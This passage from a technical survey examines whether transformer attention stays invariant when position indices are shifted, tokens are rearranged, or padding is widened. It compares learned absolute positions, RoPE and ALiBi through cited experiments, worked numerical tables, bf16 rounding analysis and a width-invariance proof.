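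Changing the indices directly avoids this problem, but the change has to apply to every token. If only the second half of a text moves, the distances between the halves grow, and RoPE and ALiBi weights can change too.

### The phase-shift study of 2022

Sinha and colleagues called their test a phase shift. They applied it to eleven models with learned absolute positions, from the RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT families. RoBERTa is an encoder similar to BERT, BART combines an encoder with a decoder, and GPT-2 and OPT are decoders that generate text.

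When the researchers moved every token, all the models did poorly. Leaving the special token that opens the text at its usual index improved the results for every model. Adding an end-of-sentence token before the sentence improved them again, probably because training sequences often contain several sentences separated by that token. The published results use both changes, so the shift is not uniform. With a shift of 100, a five-token input would have indices 1, 102, 103, 104 and 105. The gap between the first token and the rest grows by 100, so the study measures the combined effect of the gap and the shift.

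Most of the experiments measured outputs. One used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Scores fell sharply with the shift for every model family except RoBERTa. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they were not shifted.

The OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, also lost accuracy on most of six language tasks. The losses were largest when the prompt contained no worked examples. With five examples, they ranged from 2% to 40%. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, and were often less robust.

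In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues used 5,000 BLiMP sentences to compare how far away each head attends on average when the text is shifted by 0, 100, 200 and 300 positions. They weighted the distance between two tokens by the attention weight and corrected for sentence length. The curves for the different shifts differed drastically in all layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. They differed less in BART and stayed much closer together in RoBERTa. The BLiMP results put the models in the same order.

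The comparison shows that attention weights changed in GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence that they stayed the same in RoBERTa, because different attention patterns can have the same average distance. A query has an average distance of 2 whether it gives all its weight to the token two places back or splits its weight evenly between the tokens one and three places back, although the total variation distance between those two rows is 1. The researchers also sorted the heads by value before plotting them, so two heads could swap patterns without changing the curve. Comparing matched heads row by row would detect both kinds of change.

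### Attention scores in eight models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they moved every position index by the same amount. In Experiment 4, they compared four models with learned absolute positions (GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and GPT-Neo with 125 million and 1.3 billion) and four RoPE models (three Pythia models and SmolLM2 360M).

Each model read 512 sequences of 512 tokens. A quarter were Python source files, a quarter were strings of nested brackets, and the rest were written-out searches for solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model processed every sequence with position indices from 0 to 511, and again with those indices shifted by 16, 64 and 256. The researchers recorded the largest change in any attention score and divided it by the largest score.

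In the models with learned absolute positions, the largest first-layer change was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest score. The RoPE models showed only the rounding error described earlier.

The predictions differed in the same way. Under learned absolute positions, a shift changed the most likely next token at 14.0% to 87.4% of positions, depending on the model, the shift and the type of text. The log-likelihood of the text fell by 0.20 to 6.77 nats per token. The largest drop corresponds to the probability of the correct token falling by a factor of about 870 (geometric mean). With RoPE, at most 0.038% of top predictions changed, all where two tokens were nearly tied.

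The experiment compares raw scores before the softmax, so part of the change in the absolute-position models could be a constant added to a whole row, which does not affect the attention weights. The changed predictions do not rule this out, because with learned absolute positions the value vectors also contain position, and a layer's output could change even if its attention weights did not. Subtracting each row's mean before the comparison would have removed any such constant. For GPT-2, the 2022 appendix reports large changes in the attention weights themselves.

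The RoPE result has no such gap, because unchanged scores guarantee unchanged weights.

### Answers from 33 models

Experiment 5 measured answers instead of attention, but in many more models. Twelve used learned absolute positions (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), sixteen used RoPE (Pythia, GPT-J, OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5), and five used ALiBi (BLOOM). The largest had about 7 billion parameters.

Each model answered 3,000 questions, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The prompts included worked examples for five tasks: copying words, reversing the order of words, closing brackets, adding small numbers and completing a line of a Countdown search. A sixth task was to retrieve a value from a list in a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens.

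Zhang and colleagues shifted positions by 16, 64, 256 or 1,024, never beyond the range of the model's training. They did this in four ways that can occur when a program runs a model for users:

- All position indices increase directly.
- The program adds padding on the left and uses column positions.
- The program computes and stores the keys and values for the prompt up to its final question at later positions.
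- The program keeps only the first four tokens and the latest 128 in memory, and shifts their indices. The comparison is with the same limited memory at unshifted positions.

All four keep the same distances as the corresponding unshifted run. As a control, the researchers also left the opening part of the prompt at its original positions and moved only the rest, which increases the distances between the two parts.

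| Change, in 32-bit arithmetic | Learned absolute positions, shift of 256 | RoPE and ALiBi, all shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All indices, left padding or stored prompt | Accuracy falls by 13 to 52 points | Accuracy changes by at most 0.03 points |
| Limited memory | Accuracy falls by 4 to 50 points | Accuracy changes by at most 0.03 points |

When all position indices increased by 256, 70% to 100% of the answers from the models with learned absolute positions changed. Across the four kinds of shift, 40 of the 948,000 answers from the RoPE and ALiBi models changed.

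Accuracy on the same questions did change in the control, which put a gap between the two parts of the prompt, so easy questions do not explain this stability. A gap of only 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 44 points. Over all the gaps tested, the change was statistically significant in 63 of 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap, and in 19 of 20 for ALiBi.

The unchanged answers agree with the algebra and with the direct measurement of scores in four RoPE models. Alone, they would be weak evidence about attention, since many different attention maps can lead to the same answer. The evidence for ALiBi is less direct because Experiment 4 included no ALiBi model.

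Experiment 6 tested two models the researchers had trained on Countdown. One had 12 layers and RoPE, and the other had 48 layers and learned absolute positions. In the first part, the researchers gave each model a search that was already written out and checked its predictions at the points where the next step is chosen. Shifting the text by 16 and 64 positions changed none of the RoPE model's 94,278 predictions, but it changed 25.7% and 28.3% of the other model's predictions, respectively.

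The models then wrote their own searches, and the shift began partway through. The RoPE model solved 59.4% of 2,128 puzzles, and the shift changed none of the outcomes. The model with absolute positions solved 52.7% of 1,143 puzzles without a shift, but its success rate fell by 40 percentage points after a shift of 16 and by 39 after a shift of 64. A few wrong choices can ruin a search, which may explain why the loss in solved puzzles was larger than the share of changed predictions. The two models also differed in depth and training data, so the size of the gap does not measure the effect of the encoding alone.

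### Why BLOOM fails in bf16

Zhang and colleagues repeated the uniform shift in bf16. The models with learned absolute positions still lost accuracy. Most RoPE models were hardly affected, and only two of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, showed statistically significant changes. (The researchers left out Pythia 160M, which answered just 1.2% of questions correctly in bf16 even without a shift.)

The ALiBi models, by contrast, lost 0.7 to 3.3 points after a shift of 256 and 28 to 36 points after a shift of 1,024, although the same shifts were harmless in 32-bit arithmetic.

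The likely cause is how BLOOM computes ALiBi. It adds the slope times the key's index, which produces large numbers at late positions, and bf16 can be wrong by up to one part in 256, the limit given in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). For a head with a slope of 1/2, the rounding is as follows.

| Key index | Number added to the score | Gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers | Keys that share one rounded number |
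|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 256 | 128 | 1 | About 2 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 4 | About 8 |

Around index 1,024, about eight neighbouring keys receive the same ALiBi bias, so the head cannot use it to determine their order. If the program stores the sums of content score and bias in bf16, differences in content can also be lost. Suppose two neighbouring keys have content scores of 1.5 and −1.5. Ignoring their slightly different distances, the first should receive about 20 times the weight of the second. After the program adds a bias of 516, the sums are 517.5 and 514.5, which both round to 516, so the keys receive equal weight.

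Subtracting the slope times the distance avoids this. The previous token always has a penalty of 0.5 and the one before it a penalty of 1, whether at index 10 or 1,010, and bf16 represents both numbers exactly. Rounding becomes coarse only when the penalty is large, and a token with a large penalty normally has almost no weight anyway. The failure therefore comes from one version of the calculation, and ALiBi as Press and colleagues defined it should not have it. Experiment 5 could not test this prediction because all its ALiBi models came from the BLOOM family.

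ALiBi has another weakness in low precision. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty grows with distance until the attention weight rounds to zero. By the paper's calculation, this happens at a distance of 124 tokens in the steepest head of the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model. The rounding depends on the distance between tokens, so shifting the whole text neither causes it nor makes it worse.

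### Small shifts in GPT-2

One result seems to contradict the large losses under learned absolute positions. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) shifted three short texts, including "The capital of France is", by up to 10 positions. The shifts had a negligible effect on the output of six RoPE models. GPT-2's probabilities changed more, but its most likely next token stayed the same for moderate shifts.

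This is compatible with Experiment 4, where the smallest shift was 16. Even there, 86% of top predictions stayed the same in the mildest case. If three predictions each had an independent 86% chance of staying the same, all three would do so 64% of the time. The top token is also a coarse measure, since its probability can fall a long way before another token overtakes it. Marro and colleagues did not compare attention maps, so their result does not show that GPT-2's attention patterns stay the same under a small shift.

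Sinha and colleagues used the same sentence about France in example code for GPT-2 Medium, where the prediction changed from "Paris" to "the". However, their shifted version also contained two special tokens that the original did not, so the example does not show whether the new indices or the new tokens changed the prediction.

### Reliance on position and lack of training

A model with learned absolute positions might fail this test because it relies on the index itself. For instance, a head may have learned to attend to index 0 whatever token is there. The model might also fail because the shift moves text to indices that rarely appeared in training, so their position vectors are less likely to be useful.

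Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied an extreme case, in which some positions receive no training at all. They trained small models with one attention head on texts of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. When the model had to copy the token one place back, accuracy with RoPE fell only from 100% to 83% as the texts grew to 48 tokens. With learned absolute positions, it dropped to about 7% as soon as the texts exceeded the training length, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

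This happens because training doesn't correct a position vector that never enters the calculation. The vector keeps its random starting value or, if training includes a pull towards zero, shrinks. Singh and colleagues also measured attention on longer texts and found that the RoPE head still selected the right distance, while the head with absolute positions stayed fixed on a place inside the training range. Stretching the table of position vectors to cover the longer texts did not help.

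Untrained indices are therefore enough to cause a failure, but they cannot explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose shifts stayed within each model's trained range. Those shifts instead paired familiar indices with unfamiliar contexts. A decoder trained on sequences that start at index 0 always has 256 earlier tokens when it reaches index 256. After a shift of 256, the first token of the text has index 256 but no earlier tokens.

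This mismatch may matter most in decoders. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a causal mask lets a decoder compute a token's position from the number of tokens before it. After a shift, that count no longer matches the position vector. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a similar conflict explains why GPT-2 and OPT did worst. RoBERTa's bidirectional mask provides no such count, which is consistent with its greater stability. The comparison is only suggestive, because RoBERTa also had a different training task and data.

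Sinha and colleagues also suggest sparse data as an explanation. A model would have to see the same combinations of words at many positions to learn that only distance matters, and such repetition is rare in natural text. They suggest that larger models may need even more of these examples, which could be why size did not help.

Some of their results suggest that the models rely on particular positions. Accuracy did not always decline steadily with the shift, and some prompts worked better at a late position than at the start. On a paraphrase task without worked examples, OPT-30B scored highest at a shift of 300. Such improvements would be surprising if late indices were merely poorly trained. But the task had only 408 test items, so chance could account for part of the difference.

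Fine-tuning did not remove the problem. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on three small tasks at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each model at every shift. Performance dropped when the training and test shifts differed. It was also worse when both shifts were 100 than when both were 0, even though the model had been fine-tuned at the same positions used in the test. A few thousand examples were apparently not enough to make up for what the model had learned about early positions in pretraining, or had failed to learn about late ones.

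The two explanations are hard to separate because the same training data produces both. If texts nearly always start at index 0, a head can safely use the absolute index, and other starting points get little training.

### Training with shifted positions

Models with absolute positions do not have to fail when a text is shifted, if their training is changed. Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *SHAPE*, trained translation models with sinusoidal positions and added a random number between 0 and 500 to all the indices of each text. They drew a new number every time, separately for the source text and its translation. A model could then no longer use a word's index as a clue, but it could still use the difference between two indices.

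Kiyono and colleagues ran the same text through the trained encoder with shifts of 0, 100, 250 and 500 and compared the resulting vectors for each token. For a model trained with random shifts, the cosine similarity was almost always 1.0, meaning that the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. A model with ordinary training did not show this stability. Both models had the same architecture and the same kind of position vectors, so the invariance came from training. The researchers measured the encoder's vectors, not its attention weights. Similar vectors make similar attention likely in the layers that receive them but do not establish it for every head.

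They also tested translation with ten sentences joined into one sequence. Moving the first sentence to the end lowered the quality of its translation by 8.07 points in the ordinary model and by 1.45 points in the model trained with random shifts, on the 100-point BLEU scale. The move also gives the sentence new neighbours, so this test does not isolate the effect of position. On standard test texts, the ordinary model scored 30.46 and the model trained with shifts scored 30.49, so the shifts did not noticeably reduce translation quality.

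The success of SHAPE does not decide between reliance on the absolute index and lack of training at later positions, since random shifts address both. They make the absolute index uninformative, and they train the model on texts that start at later positions. The test also used no shift larger than the largest in training. A tester could separate the explanations by training with shifts of 0 to 250 and measuring attention at shifts of 300 to 500. This is possible with sinusoidal positions because every index has a defined vector. Stable attention at the new shifts would mean that the model had learned to depend on distance. A sudden change just above 250 would point to a lack of training at those indices.

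Later work has used shifted training for other purposes. *SeqPE* (2025) describes a learned encoding without a fixed table of position vectors, and shifts the starting position in 10% of the training data to stabilise training. The paper notes that RoPE and ALiBi don't need this step because the shift cancels in both.

*Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports how a different kind of shift affects attention itself. The method replaces a model's full store of keys and values with a partly compressed one, which is meant to produce the same attention as the original. The experiment moved the last 256 queries of each text to later positions and left the keys in place, so every distance between them grew. When the queries moved by about 4,000 positions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between original and compressed attention rose from 0.022 to 0.098 without shifted training,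 but only to 0.026 with it. This result measures how well the compressed version follows the original, not whether either one is invariant, because the original model's attention may itself change when distances grow.

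## Rearranging the tokens within a text

Suppose one head in a RoPE model attends mostly to the token two places back, while another attends mostly to the name "Alice" wherever it appears. Shifting every position by the same amount changes neither head's attention pattern, so a tester has to rearrange the tokens to tell the heads apart. If the tester swaps "Alice" with another word, the first head still attends mostly to the token two places back, while the second attends mostly to "Alice" in its new position.

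In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2026) call these two kinds of heads positional and symbolic. Unlike a change of padding or position indices, their test changes the text itself, so it suits lists and puzzles better than ordinary sentences, where a new word order can change the meaning.

### Attention that stays or moves

Take one query and the tokens before it. Let s(x, p) be the attention score that the query gives to a key with vector x in place p, and let xⱼ be the vector of the token that originally stands in place j. A head is positional on this text if, for every rearrangement π of the earlier tokens and every place j,

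s(x_π(j), j) = s(xⱼ, j)

Here the place is the same on both sides and the token differs. A head is symbolic if the token is the same and the place differs:

s(xⱼ, π(j)) = s(xⱼ, j)

The scores of a positional head are thus invariant under rearrangement, and those of a symbolic head are equivariant.

In the text "the cat sat down", let "down" be the query, and ignore its attention to itself. The table shows the attention of three heads before and after swapping "the" and "sat".

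| Head | Attention score | Weights on "the cat sat" | Weights on "sat cat the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0, 1, 2 for places 1, 2, 3 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| Symbolic | 0 for "the", 1 for "cat", 2 for "sat" | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Mixed | Average of the two scores above | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

All three heads have the same attention map on the original text. After the exchange, the positional head gives its largest weight to "the", which is now in position 3, while the symbolic head still gives its largest weight to "sat". The mixed head passes neither test.

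The labels describe a head's behaviour on a particular text. For instance, if all the earlier tokens have identical keys, any RoPE head is positional on that text, because it can distinguish them only by distance.

### Why a focused head cannot pass both tests

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be both positional and symbolic on a text only if it gives all the earlier tokens equal weight. The reason becomes clear from a table of the score that each token would get in each place. This is the table for the mixed head:

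| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **cat** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **sat** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The diagonal contains the scores for the original order. For a positional head, all the numbers in a column would be equal, because the token makes no difference. For a symbolic head, all the numbers in a row would be equal. A table with both properties contains a single repeated number, so the diagonal scores are equal and the softmax gives every earlier token the same weight. (The theorem leaves out the query's own key, which may receive a different share.)

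The theorem also covers heads that pass both tests only approximately. Let P be the average squared difference between an entry and the diagonal entry in its column, and let S be the same average for rows. P is zero for a positional head and S is zero for a symbolic head. The theorem states that

variance of the diagonal scores ≤ P + S

The proof goes from one diagonal entry to another in two steps. The first replaces token j in place j with token k, a move within a column. The second moves token k to place k, a move within a row. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the squared difference between the two diagonal entries is at most twice the sum of the squared changes. Averaged over all pairs, that squared difference equals twice the variance, so the factors of two cancel. For the mixed head, P and S are each 1/3 and the variance is 2/3, which equals the limit.

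If no exchange changes any score by more than 0.05, the scores of any two earlier tokens differ by at most 0.1, and no weight is more than 1.11 times another. Small averages guarantee less in a long text. If one of 1,000 keys scores 10 and the rest score 0, the variance of the scores is only 0.1, but that key receives 96% of the weight.

### The block-swap scores

Heads in trained models are rarely exactly positional or symbolic, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close each one comes. Their procedure has five steps:

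1. Record the attention weights of the last token.
2. Divide the text into blocks and average the weights within each block. Call the averages d₁, d₂ and so on.
3. Exchange blocks i and j and compute the averages for the same two places again. Call them d′ᵢ and d′ⱼ.
4. Compare the new pair (d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ) with the old pair (dᵢ, dⱼ) to get the positional score, and with the reversed pair (dⱼ, dᵢ) to get the symbolic score.
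5. Repeat this for other exchanges and average the results. Exchanges between blocks with very different attention count more, in proportion to exp(|dᵢ − dⱼ|/τ), where the constant τ controls how much more.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose two blocks have averages of 0.06 and 0.01. If these averages stay in place after the exchange, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.32. If they trade places, the scores are reversed. If both averages are 0.03 before and after, both scores are 1.

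Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the averages. If they fell from 0.06 and 0.01 to 0.006 and 0.001, the positional score would still be 1, although nine tenths of the attention had gone elsewhere. Both scores can also be high when attention is not uniform, for example if a head gives 90% of its weight to a token that never moves and spreads the rest evenly over the blocks. Reporting the total variation distance as well would show the loss of attention, and the original attention map would show the dominant token.

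### Names and colours in Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3

The main experiment used Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers of eight heads. Each prompt listed 256 names and colours in lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", then asked for the colour of one name. The model can find the answer by attending to the name or to its place in the list. Each line formed one block. Urrutia and colleagues selected nine evenly spaced lines, asked about each in turn, and swapped lines from this set.

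Heads in early layers had high positional scores, while those in later layers tended to be more symbolic. A head with a high score of one kind usually had a low score of the other. A summary of the work, Papernotes' *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, gives a correlation of −0.91 between the two scores, and a median positional score of 0.83 in the first 13 layers and 0.56 in the last 13.

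The scores also depended on which line the prompt asked about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for the first line, and the balance gradually reversed as the question moved towards the last. A label from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even within the same task.

The researchers then examined the link to RoPE's rotation speeds. The attention score is a sum with one term per rotated pair of numbers, so they could treat each pair as a small head and compute its two block-swap scores. The table gives the scores for three of the 128 pairs in one layer 12 head.

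| Pair | Rotation per token | Tokens per full turn | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 radian | 6.3 | High on both scores |
| 83 | 0.0025 radians | About 2,470 | Positional |
| 127 | 0.00011 radians | About 58,500 | Symbolic |

At about six tokens per line, the list is roughly 1,500 tokens long. Over that distance, pair 127 turns by only 9 degrees, so its term depends almost entirely on content. Pair 83 turns by more than half a circle, enough to distinguish early places from late ones. Pair 0 completes a turn about once per line, so averaging over a line removes most of the effect of position. That may be why this pair appears uniform. If so, a test with single tokens could give a different result.

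Urrutia and colleagues found the same general link between rotation speed and behaviour in Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. All these results come from the name and colour task.

Further experiments tested whether rotation speed causes the difference, using models with one layer, one head and one RoPE pair. In the index task, the model had to return the symbol at a given place among 32 tokens. In the retrieval task, it had to return the number attached to a given symbol. The index task needed a relatively fast rotation and the retrieval task a slow one or none. These experiments measured accuracy, but a proof connects the index task to attention by showing that, in a one-layer model, rearranging the earlier tokens does not change the output of a purely symbolic head, although it can change the task's correct answer.

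Some tasks need a head that uses both position and symbol. If a symbol occurs twice and the model must return the number attached to its last occurrence, the head has to match the symbol and attend more to the later occurrence. A model with one rotating pair failed at this task, while a model with one fixed pair and one slowly rotating pair solved it.

### Changes during training and with longer texts

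In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the two scores during training. They trained RoPE models with 12 layers and one head per layer on sequences of 17 tokens. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to step back, so the answer to "p q r s 3" is "q". In the letter task, the second letter of the last token matches the first letter of the answer, so the answer to "c2 a7 da" is "a7". Harder versions chain up to four such steps.

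Both scores started high in every head, because random initial weights produce nearly uniform attention. Accuracy reached its maximum only when the heads had become "pure", with one high score and one low score. The number task produced positional heads in early layers and symbolic heads in later ones, whereas the letter task produced only symbolic heads. The model learned the number task one step at a time as more positional heads appeared. It learned all versions of the letter task almost together, once the head in the last layer became symbolic. This timing suggests that high accuracy depends on pure heads, but the researchers did not test this by preventing a head from becoming pure.

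They then added irrelevant tokens to the texts. The letter model's accuracy stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, while the number model mostly failed on longer texts.

The number model relied on fast rotations in its first layers, around 0.9 radians per token, which helps to explain the difference. In a purely positional head with a rotation of 0.8 radians per token, a key at the correct distance scores 1. A key eight places from that one has turned by a further 6.4 radians, just over a full circle, and scores 0.993. A key 55 places from it scores 0.9998. Longer texts therefore contain keys that score almost as high as the correct one. Urrutia and colleagues prove that the best key's lead in such a head is at most 2π²/n² for a text of n tokens, or 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100.

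The letter model used much slower rotations, such as 0.0027 radians per token in its third layer. In the symbolic head that the researchers constructed, eight letters lie 0.785 radians apart on a circle. At that speed, RoPE turns a key by 0.27 radians over 100 tokens, too little to confuse neighbouring letters. Confusion becomes possible at about 145 tokens, but the trained model handled 850. The theory therefore predicts which task can be done on longer texts, but not how long those texts can be.

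One-step versions of the tasks gave a similar result in three commercial models that answered without a reasoning stage. The entries below are percentages of correct answers.

| Tokens before the query | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 92 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
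| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |

This is weak evidence about attention, because the experiment measured only answers. The comparison also favours the letter task, because the researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on it at 16 tokens. They set no such condition for the number task, which was already hard for two of the three models at 12 tokens.

### Exchanging tokens or exchanging vectors

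In the first layer of a RoPE model, a token's vector depends only on that token, so swapping two tokens in the prompt swaps their vectors, as the definition requires. In later layers, vectors also contain information from other tokens. Under a causal mask, swapping tokens 3 and 7 can change the vectors from position 3 onwards in every later layer, including the query's. If a head's attention then changes, the cause may be the new order or the new vectors.

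The definition avoids this problem by rearranging the vectors the head receives and keeping the query fixed. A tester can do this by saving the vectors that enter a layer, swapping two of them and recomputing only that layer's attention. But these vectors may contain information about position, which then moves with them.

The problem is most obvious with learned absolute positions, which enter the model only through the embeddings. If x is the vector that a GPT-2 head receives, s(x, p) does not depend on p. Every GPT-2 head then counts as symbolic under the definition, even one that always attends to the previous token. Exchanging tokens in the prompt would show that such a head is positional, because the position vectors stay in place.

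Hengyu Li found a related effect in the query and key matrices of seven pretrained models. The matrices of the strongest previous-token heads had a rotational structure in models with RoPE. In models with learned absolute positions or ALiBi, which add position information outside those matrices, the matrices of these heads looked like those of heads that respond to content.

Attention heads can also add position information to the vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes early heads that do this in a model with learned absolute positions. Three of them attend most to the BOS token, whose value vector is the same for every query. The weight on that token varies with the query's position, so each head's output varies too, and later layers can use that output as a position tag. RoPE models might form similar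 tags, since a causal mask lets a decoder compute absolute position.

The two kinds of exchange can therefore give different results:

| What the head responds to | Exchange of tokens in the prompt | Exchange of hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own content | Attention moves | Attention moves |
| Distance, through RoPE | Attention stays | Attention stays |
| A position tag in the vectors | Attention stays | Attention moves |

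This affects how to interpret the trend in Gemma-2. Urrutia and colleagues define the block-swap scores on hidden vectors but describe the experiment as an exchange of lines in the input. The follow-up also describes rearranging input tokens but defines the scores on hidden vectors. If the researchers exchanged hidden vectors, some later heads may have looked symbolic because they responded to position tags. If they exchanged lines in the prompt, the vectors may have changed, although moving whole lines reduces this effect because the words within each line keep their neighbours. Running both versions on the same heads would show how much the choice matters.

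Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures a RoPE head's dependence on distance without running any text. Let W₀ be the product of the head's query and key matrices, and W_Δ the same product with the RoPE rotation for distance Δ between them. The measure is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Δ − W₀‖² / ‖W₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the scores between any two given vectors are the same at all these distances. A large ρ shows only that the head can respond to distance, since it may not do so on a particular text.

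Bento found low values of ρ in the induction heads of four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. The rank correlation between ρ and the strength of this behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. Induction heads usually depend on a tag that an earlier head writes into each vector to record the previous token. Since ρ describes only how a head compares the vectors it receives, it cannot be used to tell whether those vectors contain such a tag or a tag for position.

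## Changing the length and side of the padding

Padding carries no content, and a correct padding mask keeps every real token from attending to it. Extra padding can still change the attention weights between real tokens in three ways:

- **Position indices.** With left padding and column positions, each extra padding token raises the index of every real token by one.
- **The softmax.** Unmasked padding takes a share of the attention.
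- **Array shape.** A wider array can change the rounding.

Shifted indices and visible padding are structural changes, while a new array shape is a numerical one.

### "The cat sat" at widths of 5 and 8

Widening the left-padded array from 5 to 8 columns moves the column positions of "the cat sat" from 2–4 to 5–7, but its order positions stay at 0–2. An array of width 5, with two padding tokens and three real ones, is the example in *Batch generation with GPT2*, a forum post by the programmer who added order positions to a GPT-2 text-generation routine.

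In this example, "sat" is the query and single numbers replace vectors. The content values are 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". A learned absolute position adds 0.1 times the index to each value, and the attention score is the product of the query's value and the key's value. At width 5 with column positions, the value is 1.4 for "sat" and 2.3 for "cat", so their score is 3.22. At width 8, the values are 1.7 and 2.6, and the score is 4.42.

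For RoPE, let each token be an arrow whose length is its content value, rotated by one radian per position. The score between "sat" and "cat" is then 1 × 2 × cos(1) = 1.08 at any width, because the two tokens are always one position apart.

| Position encoding | Padded width | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, column positions | 5 | 0.143 | 0.668 | 0.189 |
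| Learned, column positions | 8 | 0.112 | 0.730 | 0.158 |
| Learned, order positions | 5 or 8 | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.211 |
| RoPE, column or order positions | 5 or 8 | 0.104 | 0.466 | 0.430 |

With learned column positions, three more padding tokens move 6% of the attention to "cat", although the mask blocks all the padding. Order positions give the same weights as the unpadded text. Comparing only widths 5 and 8 would not show that the map at width 5 already differs from the unpadded one.

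### The width-invariance theorem

Kasa and colleagues state general conditions under which extra left padding changes nothing. Let Φ(i, j) stand for everything that positions i and j contribute to the interaction between two tokens, such as ALiBi's penalty. Adding t columns of padding moves every real token t columns to the right. In exact arithmetic, a classifier gives the same class scores at both widths if five conditions hold:

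1. Every position contribution ignores a common shift: Φ(i + t, j + t) = Φ(i, j).
2. The mask excludes padding from every attention and pooling operation. (Pooling combines the vectors of several tokens into one, for example by averaging them.)
3. The program reads the class scores from the same real token, or the same set of real tokens.
4. Any stored keys and values use one consistent system of position indices.
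5. No other operation depends on a token's absolute column.

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Padding does not change the embeddings of the real tokens, and their position contributions are the same at both widths, so the first layer receives the same information about them.

Now suppose that the real tokens enter some layer with the same vectors in both runs. The layer multiplies these vectors by the same matrices, which gives the same queries, keys and values. The scores s(i, j) between real tokens therefore match too. Because the mask admits the same real keys and no padding, the softmax denominator contains the same terms:

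a′(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)) = a(i, j)

Here i, j and m count real tokens only. Equal weights and equal values give equal head outputs. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the next layer again receives identical vectors. By induction this holds for every layer, so the final class scores are the same.

The theorem is about class scores, but its proof also shows that the attention weights between real tokens are identical in every head and layer. The attention result does not need the third condition, because the program reads the class scores only after computing all the attention. A program that reads the wrong column can change a label without changing any attention weight. In one check, a GPT-2 classifier that always read its first column changed all 64 test labels when the padding moved from one side to the other.

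The fifth condition rules out less obvious dependencies. For example, a program might save memory by always keeping the first four columns of a long text. Left padding would fill those columns with padding tokens, so the program would discard the real tokens it was meant to keep.

Order positions, RoPE, ALiBi and T5's relative bias all satisfy the condition on Φ, but learned absolute positions do not when the program numbers tokens by column. A padding mask cannot fix this, because the position vectors that change belong to real tokens. Kasa and colleagues prove only that the input differs, so the outputs could still agree by coincidence.

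In BERT with column positions, left padding would add different position vectors to the real tokens than right padding would. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* overlooks this effect when it argues that the side of the padding does not matter in encoders such as BERT and T5, because they ignore padding during attention. The argument does work for T5.

### Padding that enters the softmax

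If the masking condition fails, padding takes a share α of a query's attention. Let y be the head's output with the padding masked, and let y_pad be the average of the padding's value vectors, weighted by their attention. The faulty output is a mixture of the two:

y′ = (1 − α)y + αy_pad

The error y′ − y is therefore α(y_pad − y). If no value vector is longer than C, the error cannot exceed 2Cα. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical study of how models handle unfamiliar instructions, relates this limit to the number of padding tokens m:

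‖y′ − y‖ ≤ 2Cα ≤ 2C · m · exp(−Δ)

The bound requires Δ, the score of some real token minus the highest score of any padding token, to be positive. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) derives a similar result, in which the output stays stable if there are few padding tokens or their scores are low enough.

With a gap of 10, 100 padding tokens can receive at most 0.5% of the attention, but 10,000 can receive up to 31%. A masking fault that goes unnoticed with little padding may therefore become serious as padding increases.

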